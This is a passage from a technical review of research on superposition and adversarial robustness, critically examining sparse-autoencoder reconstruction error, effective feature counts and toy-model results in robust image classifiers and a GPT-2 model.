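For comparison, an ImageNet image with every value at one half has an L2 length of about 194, so a typical training limit of 3 is around 1.5% of that length. The percentages are not directly comparable, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in a deep layer. Still, the small-network results suggest that robust classifiers should keep some superposition.

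Gorton and Lewis trained their networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with each attack limited to 10% of the input's length. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than networks trained without attacks. Superposition fell even though all the features in these data are equally common and equally useful, with no fragile kind to discard as there is in the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues.

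In one pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. The robust network's average could be lower just because it represents fewer features. If 29 of 100 features disappeared and the other 71 overlapped exactly as before, the average over all pairs would halve. Gorton and Lewis's diagrams of which features overlap look very similar for standard and robust networks trained at the same sparsity, which is some evidence that the arrangement of features mostly survived.

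Robust networks were also often more robust than their features per dimension predicted. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to how the features are arranged. The biases may also contribute, because a more negative bias cuts off small false readings but does not affect the number of features per dimension. Even in a network built to show superposition, then, superposition does not explain all of the gain in robustness. Image classifiers have more ways to become robust, so a strongly robust classifier need not have much less superposition than a weakly robust one.

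### Which features disappear

Elimadi used the same kind of network to investigate why superposition falls, and counted a feature as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. With equally strong features, the adversarially trained network dropped more of them than the standard one at each of four sparsities between 78% and 90%. Gorton and Lewis's finding already implied that columns were lost or shortened, since the total squared weight can fall only in those ways. Elimadi's count also shows that many columns shrank almost to nothing.

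Elimadi chose the four sparsities because the effect appears consistently there. At 70% and below, both networks drop most features, and at 98% and above, both represent all of them. If the features in photographs are each active less than 2% of the time, these results give no clear reason to expect a robust classifier to drop any. Gorton and Lewis's networks do not test this case, because even their sparsest features were active in 10% of inputs.

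In the second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity, while the standard network dropped none at sparsities of 88% and 90%. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent.

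The match is exact, but the data make it almost inevitable. At 90% sparsity, about three strong features are active in a typical input, each with a value near 5.7, so the input has a length of between 9 and 10. The attack limit is 10% of the average length, or about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore shift any weak feature by more than four times its largest value. Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the two strengths. Testing a range of strengths would show how weak a feature has to be before the network drops it.

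These weak features are also less useful than the non-robust features of a classifier. Recovering one reduces the squared error by at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong feature. In the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the weak coordinates together predicted the label better than the strong one did. Elimadi's result shows that adversarial training removes fragile features that are nearly useless, but it does not show whether adversarial training removes fragile features that a classifier relies on. Elimadi accepts that the constructed data only approximate the classification case.

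Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfere more than the retained ones, but the printed method cannot support this. It calculates interference from $WW^\top$, which compares the 20 hidden dimensions, while the overlaps between the 100 features are in $W^\top W$. For the pentagon, $WW^\top$ is 2.5 times the identity matrix, so the printed formula gives zero interference for five features that overlap heavily. The formula may be a misprint, since $WW^\top$ has only 20 rows, not one for each of the 100 features.

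Even with the right matrix, Elimadi's interpretation of the scores would be doubtful. Elimadi adds up a feature's overlaps with all the others and takes a total near −1 as a sign of antipodal pairs. But the total is also −1 in the pentagon, where it is 2(0.31) − 2(0.81), and in any other set of unit vectors that add up to zero.

### From features to neurons

None of these adversarial training results is about single neurons. The hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating it changes every hidden unit but leaves $W^\top W$, and therefore the network's behaviour, unchanged. The individual units therefore have no meaning that adversarial training could make clearer.

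Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features of unequal importance, five neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. The ReLU makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When each was active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron and the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 8%, every neuron was polysemantic.

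In that version, more superposition does go with more polysemantic neurons. If adversarial training reduced the number of features in a classifier's layer, the most important remaining features should get their own neurons first. This is an extrapolation, because Elhage and colleagues varied feature sparsity here and did not attack the network.

### Known features in a vision transformer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked for the same pattern in a classifier of real images. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with an extra layer of between 2 and 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. The directions that produce the scores act as known features, and they have to overlap if the layer has fewer than ten dimensions. For each successful attack, they compared the changes in the scores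 of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. Attacks still succeeded with 10 dimensions, and they conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. They leave the effect of adversarial training on the overlaps to future work.

Networks trained from different random starting points also developed similar overlaps, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Related classes such as cat and dog tended to lie close together. Overlaps that come from the data should be much the same in every network, at least between classes. This weakens one argument for superposition from the metamer experiments of Feather and colleagues, in which each standard network ignored differences between images in its own way.

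### Fewer features or less overlap

Superposition can fall because a layer represents fewer features, or because the same features overlap less. The small networks have little room to reduce overlap. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the sum of all the squared dot products, including each vector's with itself, is at least n²/m. Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions already reach this minimum, which is 12.5. A network that has spread its features evenly can change which ones overlap, for example by forming antipodal pairs, but it cannot reduce the total without dropping or shortening some. A layer in a real classifier may have dimensions it barely uses, and it could use them to spread the same features further apart.

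If robust training removes features, some features in a standard classifier should have no counterpart in a robust one. These should be features that a small perturbation can swamp, such as faint textures. The robust classifier should also be less accurate on clean images. ResNet-50's 13-point drop at an L2 limit of 3 fits removal better than rearrangement, though a harder decision boundary could also lower accuracy. Wider networks should show why the features were lost. Features dropped for lack of room should return when the layer has more neurons, but features that were too fragile, like Elimadi's 70, should not.

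If adversarial training keeps the same features but makes them overlap less, nearly every feature in the standard classifier should have a counterpart in the adversarially trained one that responds to the same photographs, and the counterparts' directions should be closer to perpendicular to one another. The layer's activations should vary along more dimensions. Altering an image to activate one feature more strongly should affect fewer unrelated features, and accuracy on clean images should hardly change.

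Gorton and Lewis measured the error of a sparse autoencoder on ResNet-18, which could fall in either of these ways. Neither allows for an increase in the number of features, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training shifts from reducing the number of features towards increasing it as networks gain capacity.

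## Sparse autoencoders trained on robust models

Gorton and Lewis tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition in a real network, as it does in the small ones, by comparing the reconstruction errors of SAEs trained on standard and robust classifiers.

### Reconstruction error in four ResNet-18s

They used four ImageNet classifiers released by Salman and colleagues: a standard ResNet-18 and three adversarially trained ones, with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5 on the attacks. Salman and colleagues trained every model in this family from scratch for 90 epochs (passes through the data), with the same learning-rate schedule and weight decay, so the attacks during training are the only deliberate difference between the four.

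A ResNet processes an image in four stages, groups of layers that work at progressively lower resolution. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the output of each stage, with eight times as many dictionary directions as the stage has channels. They trained both L1 and TopK SAEs, and used the TopK ones, with k set to 8, 16 or 32, for the main comparison. Fixing k gives the SAEs for every network the same L0. They also standardised each network's activations using that network's mean and standard deviation, because the four networks' activations had somewhat different distributions.

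At any given k, the SAEs had lower reconstruction error on the more robust networks.

The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. The stages of a ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512. Gorton and Lewis write "ResNet18" everywhere else, so the listed widths are probably a mistake. If so, the dictionaries have between 512 and 4,096 directions, not between 2,048 and 16,384, and a k of 32 is half the number of dimensions in the first stage. An SAE that can use that many directions at once is hardly sparse, so the results for the later stages and for small k deserve more weight.

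### Why higher error might mean more superposition

Gorton and Lewis expect more superposition to raise SAE error, partly because the layer then has more features, and more of them are active on any one image, while the dictionary size and k stay the same. They add that crowded feature directions are hard to tell apart, so the SAE will sometimes mistake one strong feature for several active ones and sometimes miss a weak one.

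They say the only alternative to their conclusion is that some other change in the network lowers SAE error independently of superposition, and they have no hypothesis about what that change could be. In a footnote, they argue that their account should get credit for predicting a surprising result even if someone later proposes another explanation.

If adversarial training would probably lower SAE error anyway, for reasons unrelated to superposition, the successful prediction is only weak evidence for the superposition account. There are several such reasons.

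### Lower error without less superposition

A layer with four neurons that represents four independently varying features in perpendicular directions has no superposition. If the features account for 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the activation vector's squared length on every input, an SAE that has learned these four directions but can use only two at a time keeps the two largest and leaves 10% unexplained.

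If the four features instead have equal shares of 0.25, the same SAE leaves 50% unexplained. This error is five times as high as in the other layer, even though both layers have four features, four dimensions and no overlap.

(With only four dimensions, an SAE with spare directions could point some of them at common combinations of features and do better than this. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, there are far too many combinations for an eightfold dictionary to cover.)

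Adversarial training could plausibly make features contribute less equally to the activation vector. An attacker can easily change features that respond to faint patterns, so a robust network might weaken them without removing them. The strong features would then make up more of the vector, and SAE error would fall even though the network still represented every feature in its original direction.

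Whether standardising the activations removes this difference depends on how researchers do it and on how the features line up with the neurons:

- If they divide the whole layer by one standard deviation, all four features shrink or grow by the same factor. Their shares stay the same, and so do the errors of 10% and 50%.
- If they divide each neuron by its own standard deviation, and each feature has its own neuron, every feature ends up the same size. The SAE then leaves 50% unexplained in both layers, and the difference disappears.
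- If they divide each neuron by its own standard deviation, but every neuron mixes all four features with weights of +½ or −½, the neurons all have the same variance to begin with. Standardising changes nothing, and the errors stay at 10% and 50%.

Gorton and Lewis's description of their standardisation could mean one value per layer or one per neuron. Even the stricter per-neuron version works poorly when neurons are polysemantic, as many are in standard networks. It also makes the error depend on how well features align with neurons. If they aligned better in the robust network than in the standard one, standardising each neuron would equalise more of the robust network's features and raise its error. That would bias the experiment against the result they found.

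A better correction is to whiten each layer's activations, which means rescaling them to have the same variance along all their principal directions (the perpendicular directions along which they vary most). In the example, both layers would then have an error of 50%, however the features were rotated. In a real network, whitening also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise, so it would be best to report SAE error both with and without it.

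The effect need not be small in a layer of realistic size. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions, and the variance along its j-th principal direction is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, so that a larger α means a steeper fall. If we keep the 32 directions with the most variance, the share we lose is

$$1-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{32} j^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{512} j^{-\alpha}}.$$

This is 40% with α = 1 and 25% with α = 1.2. An SAE can choose a different set of directions for every input, so its error would not match these figures, but a steeper fall would also reduce its error. Measuring α in the four ResNet-18s would take much less work than training the SAEs did.

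SAE error can also fall when sparser features increase superposition. In the small networks of Gorton and Lewis, superposition increases with sparsity. When all 100 features are active on every input, the hidden layer represents about 20, all of which are always active. When each feature is active on one input in ten, the layer represents more than 20 features, but on average no more than 10 are active at once. An SAE with 15 active directions per input would have too few for every input in the layer without superposition, but enough for at least about 96% of inputs in the layer with superposition, provided it picked the right ones.

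This comparison involves two different datasets, whereas the four ResNet-18s were all given the same photographs. It still means that the argument from the number of active features works only if the features of robust and standard networks are about equally sparse. They may not be, because Chen and colleagues found with Network Dissection that robust networks have more channels that detect colours and sky and fewer that detect dogs. Colours and sky probably appear in more photographs than dogs do, which would make the robust network's features less sparse and its SAE error higher. This difference would therefore work against the result on ResNet-18 and could not explain it.

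Gorton and Lewis could have calibrated their measure by training SAEs on their own small networks, where the number of features per dimension is known. The ResNet-18 result would be more convincing if SAE error in those networks rose with the number of features per dimension and fell when they trained the same network adversarially.

### Accuracy falls along with SAE error

Clean accuracy also falls with each increase in the limit, from about 70% for the standard network to 46% at a limit of 5. SAE error therefore falls along with both vulnerability and accuracy, and the four ResNet-18s alone are not enough to separate the two effects. A less accurate network may retain less information about each image, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct regardless of how it arranges its features.

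Salman and colleagues also trained six ResNet-18s with smaller perturbation limits, from 0.01 to 0.5. Clean accuracy is 68.77% at a limit of 0.1, one point below the standard network, and 65.49% at 0.5. If SAE error fell noticeably at 0.1, the loss of accuracy could hardly explain it. However, these networks are only weakly robust, so the change might be too small to detect. Another test would be to stop training a standard ResNet-18 when its accuracy is around 53% and compare its SAE error with that of the robust network at a limit of 3. If the errors were similar, SAE error would probably vary with accuracy.

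A network with lower ImageNet accuracy can still have layers that contain more useful information for some other tasks. Salman and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer, a linear classifier, on other datasets. With a standard ResNet-18, the new classifier reached 75.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.86% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With a ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, it reached 90.56% and 72.19%, although that network's ImageNet accuracy is 17 points lower.

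The advantage was largest on datasets such as CIFAR, whose images are tiny, and much smaller on some others, such as photographs of flowers and pets. Salman and colleagues suspect that this has to do with fine detail. A robust network ignores differences smaller than its perturbation limit, which matters little if the images contain no fine detail. This supports the idea that robust networks drop or shrink the features that respond to fine detail. SAE error would fall in either case, but the number of features would fall only if the network drops them.

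Wider networks lose less accuracy to adversarial training. With a perturbation limit of 3, a ResNet-50 is 13.0 points less accurate on clean images than its standard version. The gap is 10.1 points for a version twice as wide and 8.2 points for one four times as wide. Either reduced superposition or a more complicated decision boundary could explain this, as with Mądry and colleagues' finding about width. SAEs trained on the wide and narrow versions could help decide between these explanations by showing whether the wide robust networks have features that the narrow ones lack.

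### SAEs on networks with random weights

Several groups have tested SAEs on networks that have learned nothing, and the SAEs often do surprisingly well. They should do badly if SAE error reflects how a network has learned to arrange its features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of three image encoders, using about 910,000 slices from CT and MRI scans. The encoders were BiomedParse, an existing model trained on biomedical images; DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model; and a version of BiomedParse with random weights. For each encoder, they trained 32 SAEs with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, and measured R², ROC-AUC and monosemanticity. R² is the share of the variance that the SAE reconstructs. ROC-AUC measures how well a classifier can recognise anatomy from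 the SAE's activations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their monosemanticity score is high when the images that most strongly activate a direction all show the same few organs.

| Encoder | R² of the SAEs | ROC-AUC | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | 0.038–0.202 |
| BiomedParse, trained | 0.890–0.941 | about 0.82 at best | 0.036–0.394 |
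| DINOv3, trained | 0.649–0.841 | about 0.85 at best | 0.356–0.714 |

The best SAE trained on the random encoder reconstructed activations better than any SAE trained on DINOv3, but a classifier performed poorly on its output. Wesp and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is not enough to show that a representation is meaningful.

SAEs had much higher error on DINOv3 than on the trained BiomedParse, yet found more monosemantic directions in DINOv3. This is some evidence against treating low SAE error as a sign of interpretability. However, the two encoders differ in architecture, training data and number of dimensions (1,024 against 1,536). The comparison between the four ResNet-18s is much cleaner because they share an architecture and a dataset, but it still relies on the assumption that SAE error fell because the models became more interpretable.

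Language models give similar results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies in which they had replaced every weight with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the original weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the trained and random models explained about as much of their models' activations and scored about equally well on automated interpretability. In this test, a language model describes what activates an SAE direction, and a language model then uses the description to predict where the direction is active. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models.

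For comparison, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of words, and SAEs reconstructed its activations far less well. So the error depended heavily on structure in the input and only weakly on what the network had learned. They offer two possible explanations. Text may already have a sparse structure that a random network passes on, or a random network may itself make its activations sparser. They built toy models to show that both are plausible, but did not decide between them.

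If photographs have a similar structure, SAE error in an image classifier partly measures how much of that structure reaches the layer. Engstrom and colleagues could reconstruct recognisable images from a robust network's second-to-last layer but usually not from a standard network's. Perhaps robust networks preserve more of the sparse structure of photographs, which makes their activations easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This is speculation, but a procedure like that of Heap and colleagues could test part of it. Adversarial training changes the size of a network's weights as well as what the network computes. Researchers could randomise the weights of each of the four ResNet-18s while preserving their mean and variance, then train SAEs on the randomised networks. If SAE error still fell as the perturbation limit rose, SAE error would depend on the size of the weights.

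Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones. In a random model, each SAE direction tended to respond to one word or a few, whatever the layer. In a trained model, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. The range of words was therefore more informative than how well the directions reconstructed the activations. The same may be true of the range of inputs in robust image classifiers, but Gorton and Lewis report only error and the number of active directions.

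An SAE can have low reconstruction error even if it has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values during training. Some of the frozen versions reconstructed activations as well as fully trained SAEs, and their directions were nearly as interpretable. Low error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. An easy control for the ResNet-18 experiment would be to train SAEs with frozen random decoders on all four networks. If their error also fell as robustness increased, the improvement would not depend on finding the right features.

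These studies show that SAE error responds to things other than superposition, none of which Gorton and Lewis tested for, but they don't show that Gorton and Lewis are wrong. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise say that untested confounds limit what the ResNet-18 result implies about the number of features and the interference between them. They contrast that result with *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, in which an entropy-based count of SAE features sometimes rose under adversarial training.

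### Attacked images activate more SAE directions

Gorton and Lewis also used SAEs to study the attacks. If an attack works by exploiting interference, it should activate many otherwise inactive features. They attacked images with either a single gradient step or several steps of PGD, and counted the active SAE directions in the network's first layer and in each of its four stages. The counts must come from L1 SAEs, since a TopK SAE always has k active directions. Each count is an average over 100,000 images.

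| Layer | Clean images | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| first layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the final stage, the multi-step attack activates 2.8 times as many directions as clean images do. Gorton and Lewis suggest that taking several steps helps an attack build up interference from layer to layer.

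In September 2025, they corrected the figure that plots these ratios, because a bug in the plotting code had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. Their description of the single-step attack still does not match the table. They say the increase stays near 1.3-fold from the first layer through stage 3, but in the table it is 1.10-fold in stage 2 and 1.03-fold in stage 3.

The single-step attack activated hardly any extra directions in the final stage, which is a problem for their interpretation. Single-step attacks can be very effective against standard networks, as they were in Dong and colleagues' experiments. If this one was anywhere near as effective, an attack can succeed without activating many additional features, though the multi-step attack might still work by activating them.

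The large increase under the multi-step attack has at least two other possible explanations. The attack repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, so it may produce activations much larger than any in the SAE's training data. An L1 SAE sets a direction to zero only when its reading falls below a threshold, and larger activations push more readings above their thresholds. The attack may also activate non-robust features, which would be newly active even if no two features overlapped.

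The count of 351 is also too high to trust. The final stage of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, so the SAE would be using more than two thirds as many directions as there are dimensions. An SAE can identify the active features when there are few, but when there are hundreds, many different combinations of directions can produce nearly the same activation vector, and the SAE may not pick the one the network uses.

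A more specific test would check whether the directions the attack activates overlap with the features of the class it favours, as the superposition account predicts. Adding random noise of the same length as the attack to the images would provide a useful comparison, because noise can produce unusual activations without targeting any feature. The account also predicts that attacks should activate fewer extra directions in robust networks than in the standard one. Gorton and Lewis report one set of counts without naming the model or the size of the attack, so readers can't check this second prediction from the table.

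### A vision transformer trained on blur and noise

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) seems at first to contradict the ResNet-18 result. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that Google had trained on ImageNet. Each copy was fine-tuned on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three strengths. They then trained L1 SAEs and a variant of TopK SAEs on the output of the second-to-last layer, with 32 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

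Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy or clean images. To see whether the network's internal representation had changed, Gao and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the SAE activations for each clean image and those for a corrupted copy. With both kinds of SAE, the distribution of similarities was almost the same as for the original network, although the activations should have become more alike if the network had learned to ignore blur. Gao and colleagues conclude that the improvement in robustness may not come from fundamental changes in what the network represents.

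They call their method adversarial fine-tuning, but they did not choose the blur and noise to do the most damage to the network. The superposition account gives no reason to expect a change here, because random noise pushes overlapping features in unrelated directions that mostly cancel. Feather and colleagues' result fits this, since adversarial training made a network's metamers more recognisable but training on random perturbations did not.

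Similarity between clean and corrupted images is also a different measurement from SAE error. It measures how far blurring an image moves its activations, and it could stay the same while the number of features in the layer changed. The fine-tuning was light, with at most ten passes over 10,000 images, while Salman and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on all of ImageNet. So the result from Gao and colleagues provides little evidence about superposition in adversarially trained networks. It is mainly useful as a baseline, because a similar comparison on a transformer trained with PGD would show which changes depend on the perturbations being adversarial.

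### A robust language model

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, reports that adversarial training also lowers SAE error in a language model. Elimadi continued training copies of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on a billion words and word fragments. One copy was trained normally and the others against PGD attacks on the vectors that represent the input words. With the same dictionary size and L0, SAEs had 2.65% lower error on the main robust model than on the normally trained copy. This gap is small but well outside the variation between SAEs trained from different random starts. The variance of the activations also fell off more steeply across their principal directions in the robust model, and this steepness tended to increase with robustness across seven models. Elimadi takes this as confirmation that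 the change is not an artifact of SAE training, but, as with the four perpendicular features, a steeper fall can lower SAE error with no change in superposition. To test whether the robust model was easier to reverse-engineer, Elimadi looked for each model's circuit for working out which of two named people in a sentence is the recipient. A circuit is a set of connections inside the network that can do the task without the rest. The normally trained model needed fewer connections to reproduce 70% of the full network's performance, and both models needed about 1,000 to reproduce 85%. To reproduce 95%, the robust model needed about 2,000 and the normally trained one about 16,000. Lower SAE error therefore went with a smaller circuit only when the circuit had to reproduce nearly all of the network's performance.

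## Effective feature counts in robust models

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Leonard Bereska and colleagues use SAEs to estimate the number of features in a layer, and they find that adversarial training sometimes raises it. SAE reconstruction error does not give this number. If Bereska and colleagues are right, the lower SAE error that Gorton and Lewis found in robust ImageNet models may not mean that robust training reduces superposition in general.

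### From SAE activations to a count

The simplest count would include every SAE direction that ever activates, but a direction that responds to one image in a million would then count as much as one that is always on. Bereska and colleagues weight each direction by how much the layer uses it:

1. Train an L1 SAE with D directions on the layer's activations, and run it on many inputs.
2. For each direction i, add up its activation z over all inputs s, and divide by the total for all directions. This is the direction's share:

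$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}.$$

3. Compute the entropy of the shares, which is high when many directions have similar shares and zero when one direction has everything:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

4. The number of effective features is F = exp(H), which lies between 1 and D.
5. Divide by the number of neurons N to get the measure of superposition, F/N.

In a convolutional layer, each position in the image counts as a separate input, and N is the number of channels. A direction that activates at strength 1 on one input in ten has the same share as a direction that activates at 0.1 on every input.

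Suppose an SAE finds four directions with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.28, so F is about 3.6. The table shows how F changes with the shares.

| Change | Shares | F |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.6 |
| use becomes equal | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 |
| one direction dominates | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.6 |
| the SAE splits the largest direction in two | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 4.7 |

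The effective feature count can change without the network gaining or losing a feature. It can rise because the layer uses its features more evenly, or because the sparse autoencoder represents one feature with two directions.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so F/N above 1 means superposition. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns messages made of one symbol at a time, whereas a layer carries many features at once. If the four features above vary independently, they need four perpendicular directions to avoid interference, however weak the last one is, so 3.6 neurons would not be enough. The paper gives the example of a network with 1,000 features and an F of 50, because most of the features rarely activate. In a layer of 50 neurons, F/N would be 1, indicating no superposition,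 even though 1,000 directions in 50 dimensions have to overlap.

F is therefore closer to a measure of how widely a layer spreads its activity than to a literal count. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks, not as an absolute number. Even for comparisons, it would help to report it with two related measures from their appendix. One counts the directions with any activity, and the other is 1/Σp², which gives more weight to the largest shares. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, these are 4 and 3.3, and with equal shares both are 4. If adversarial training raised F but left the plain count unchanged, the layer would probably be spreading its activity more evenly across its active directions.

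### Checking the measure

Bereska and colleagues validated F on 100 small networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, each compressing 20 features into 5 neurons. They varied the sparsity of the features from almost none to 99.9% and gave them unequal importance. In these networks they could calculate superposition directly from the weights. They then trained SAEs with 40 directions on the hidden activations, as they would have to with a real network, and computed F from the SAEs alone. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94.

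Another method calculated features per dimension from the SAE's weights, but it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the correct values were between 1 and 4.

The correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that F tracks changes in superposition caused by sparsity. But none of the 100 networks was adversarially trained, and adversarial training might change other things that affect F, such as how evenly a layer uses its features. The small robust networks of Gorton and Lewis or Elimadi would be good for testing whether F still tracks superposition, because their features per dimension are known.

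The count also depends on the SAE's settings. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained to detect whether certain groups of bits contain an odd number of ones. They varied the SAE's dictionary size from 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, which they attribute to the SAE splitting features into finer and finer ones. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

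They used 0.1 in all the adversarial training experiments, the lowest penalty at which F levelled off in that test. Whether 0.1 is strong or weak for another network depends on the size of its activations. For SAE directions of length 1 that match perpendicular features, minimising the L1 loss gives

$$z_i = \max(0,\; a_i - \lambda/2),$$

so the SAE subtracts a fixed amount from every feature's strength $a_i$. With λ = 0.1, it subtracts 0.05. Suppose four features are always active at strengths 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The SAE reads 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and F is 3.4. If every activation in the layer were half as large, the SAE would read 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and F would fall to 2.7, although the network represents the same features in the same proportions.

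(The paper's appendix gives a different solution, in which $z_i$ is proportional to 1/λ. The penalty would then cancel out of the shares, and F would hardly depend on it, which does not fit the paper's own results with different penalties.)

Activations are usually rescaled first so that the same penalty has the same effect on different networks. One method, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, multiplies each dataset of activations by a constant so that the average length of an activation vector is the square root of the number of dimensions. Bereska and colleagues do not describe any rescaling. Adversarial training could change the size of a layer's activations, but without knowing the direction of the change, we can't say whether it would raise or lower their feature counts.

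According to Marshall and Kirchner's coding argument, dropout should make neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered the effective feature count F by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow networks. They suggest that fewer features fit because storing each one redundantly takes up room. A fall in F therefore does not imply that individual neurons have become less polysemantic.

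### The adversarial training experiments

Bereska and colleagues trained several kinds of network against PGD attacks:

- On MNIST, networks with a single hidden layer, either fully connected with 8 to 512 neurons or convolutional with 8 to 64 filters.
- On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), somewhat deeper networks of both types.
- On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18s of several widths.

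They varied the difficulty of the task by using 2, 3, 5 or all 10 classes, and trained with perturbation limits of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They repeated the main comparisons with three random starts. They then trained a separate SAE for each layer, with four times as many directions as the layer has neurons or channels, and calculated F both for clean images and for images attacked at the limit used in training.

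To summarise each condition in one number, they fitted a straight line to F against the perturbation limit and divided its slope by F at a limit of zero. A normalised slope of −2 means that F falls by 60% as the limit rises from 0 to 0.3, and a slope of 3.3 means that it doubles. Each fit pooled the counts for clean and attacked images, and they averaged the slopes across each network's layers, weighted by the number of parameters in each layer.

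With two classes, F rose to as much as twice its starting value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers. With three classes, it often rose at a limit of 0.1 but fell below its starting value at a limit of 0.3. Across conditions, each increase in the number of classes (2 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 10) lowered the slope of F against the limit by about 0.75. At a limit of 0.3, using ten classes instead of two therefore lowers F by about two thirds of its starting value. Slopes were also lower on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST.

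Width had the opposite effect. In the networks with one hidden layer, adversarial training lowered F for every number of classes when the layer had only 8 neurons or 8 filters. With 512 neurons or 64 filters, it raised F even for ten classes.

In the ResNet-18s, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers by up to 50%, left it about the same in the middle layers, and increased it up to fourfold in the late layers. In a network a quarter as wide, the gain in the late layers disappeared and the loss in the early ones was smaller. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to fine detail that an attacker can easily change, while late layers represent more meaningful properties and can safely add more of them. The loss in early layers fits Chen and colleagues' observation that robust ImageNet models have less varied filters in the first layer.

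### Abundance and scarcity

Bereska and colleagues conclude that whether adversarial training increases or decreases the number of features depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. In what they call the abundance regime, the task is easy enough to leave spare capacity, and the network adds features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task already uses all of the network's capacity, and adversarial training reduces the number of features.

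Elhage and colleagues predicted the scarcity regime, and Elimadi's small networks fit it, since they dropped their weakest features. Those networks could hardly have shown the abundance regime, because they had 100 features to represent in only 20 dimensions. The abundance regime also has a plausible explanation: Mądry and colleagues expect a robust network to have a more complicated decision boundary, which could need more features.

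The two regimes describe the trends but aren't yet a theory that can predict new cases. Nobody has defined the ratio of demand to capacity as a number, so we can't calculate where a given network would cross from one regime to the other.

Bereska and colleagues also list several patterns they cannot explain, including the rise and fall of F in the three-class networks and the gap between the counts for clean and attacked images, which ranges from negligible to large. Some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, contrary to the trend. The results were statistically significant for convolutional networks (p below 0.02) but not for equivalent fully connected ones (p about 0.09). Adversarial training reduced F most in the first layer of the fully connected networks but in the second layer of the convolutional ones.

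### How strong the attacks were

Bereska and colleagues do not name the norm in which they measure the perturbation limit, but their attack settings suggest L-infinity. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01, the same settings Mądry and colleagues used for an L-infinity limit of 0.3. If the norm is L-infinity, an attacker can change every pixel by almost a third of the range from black to white.

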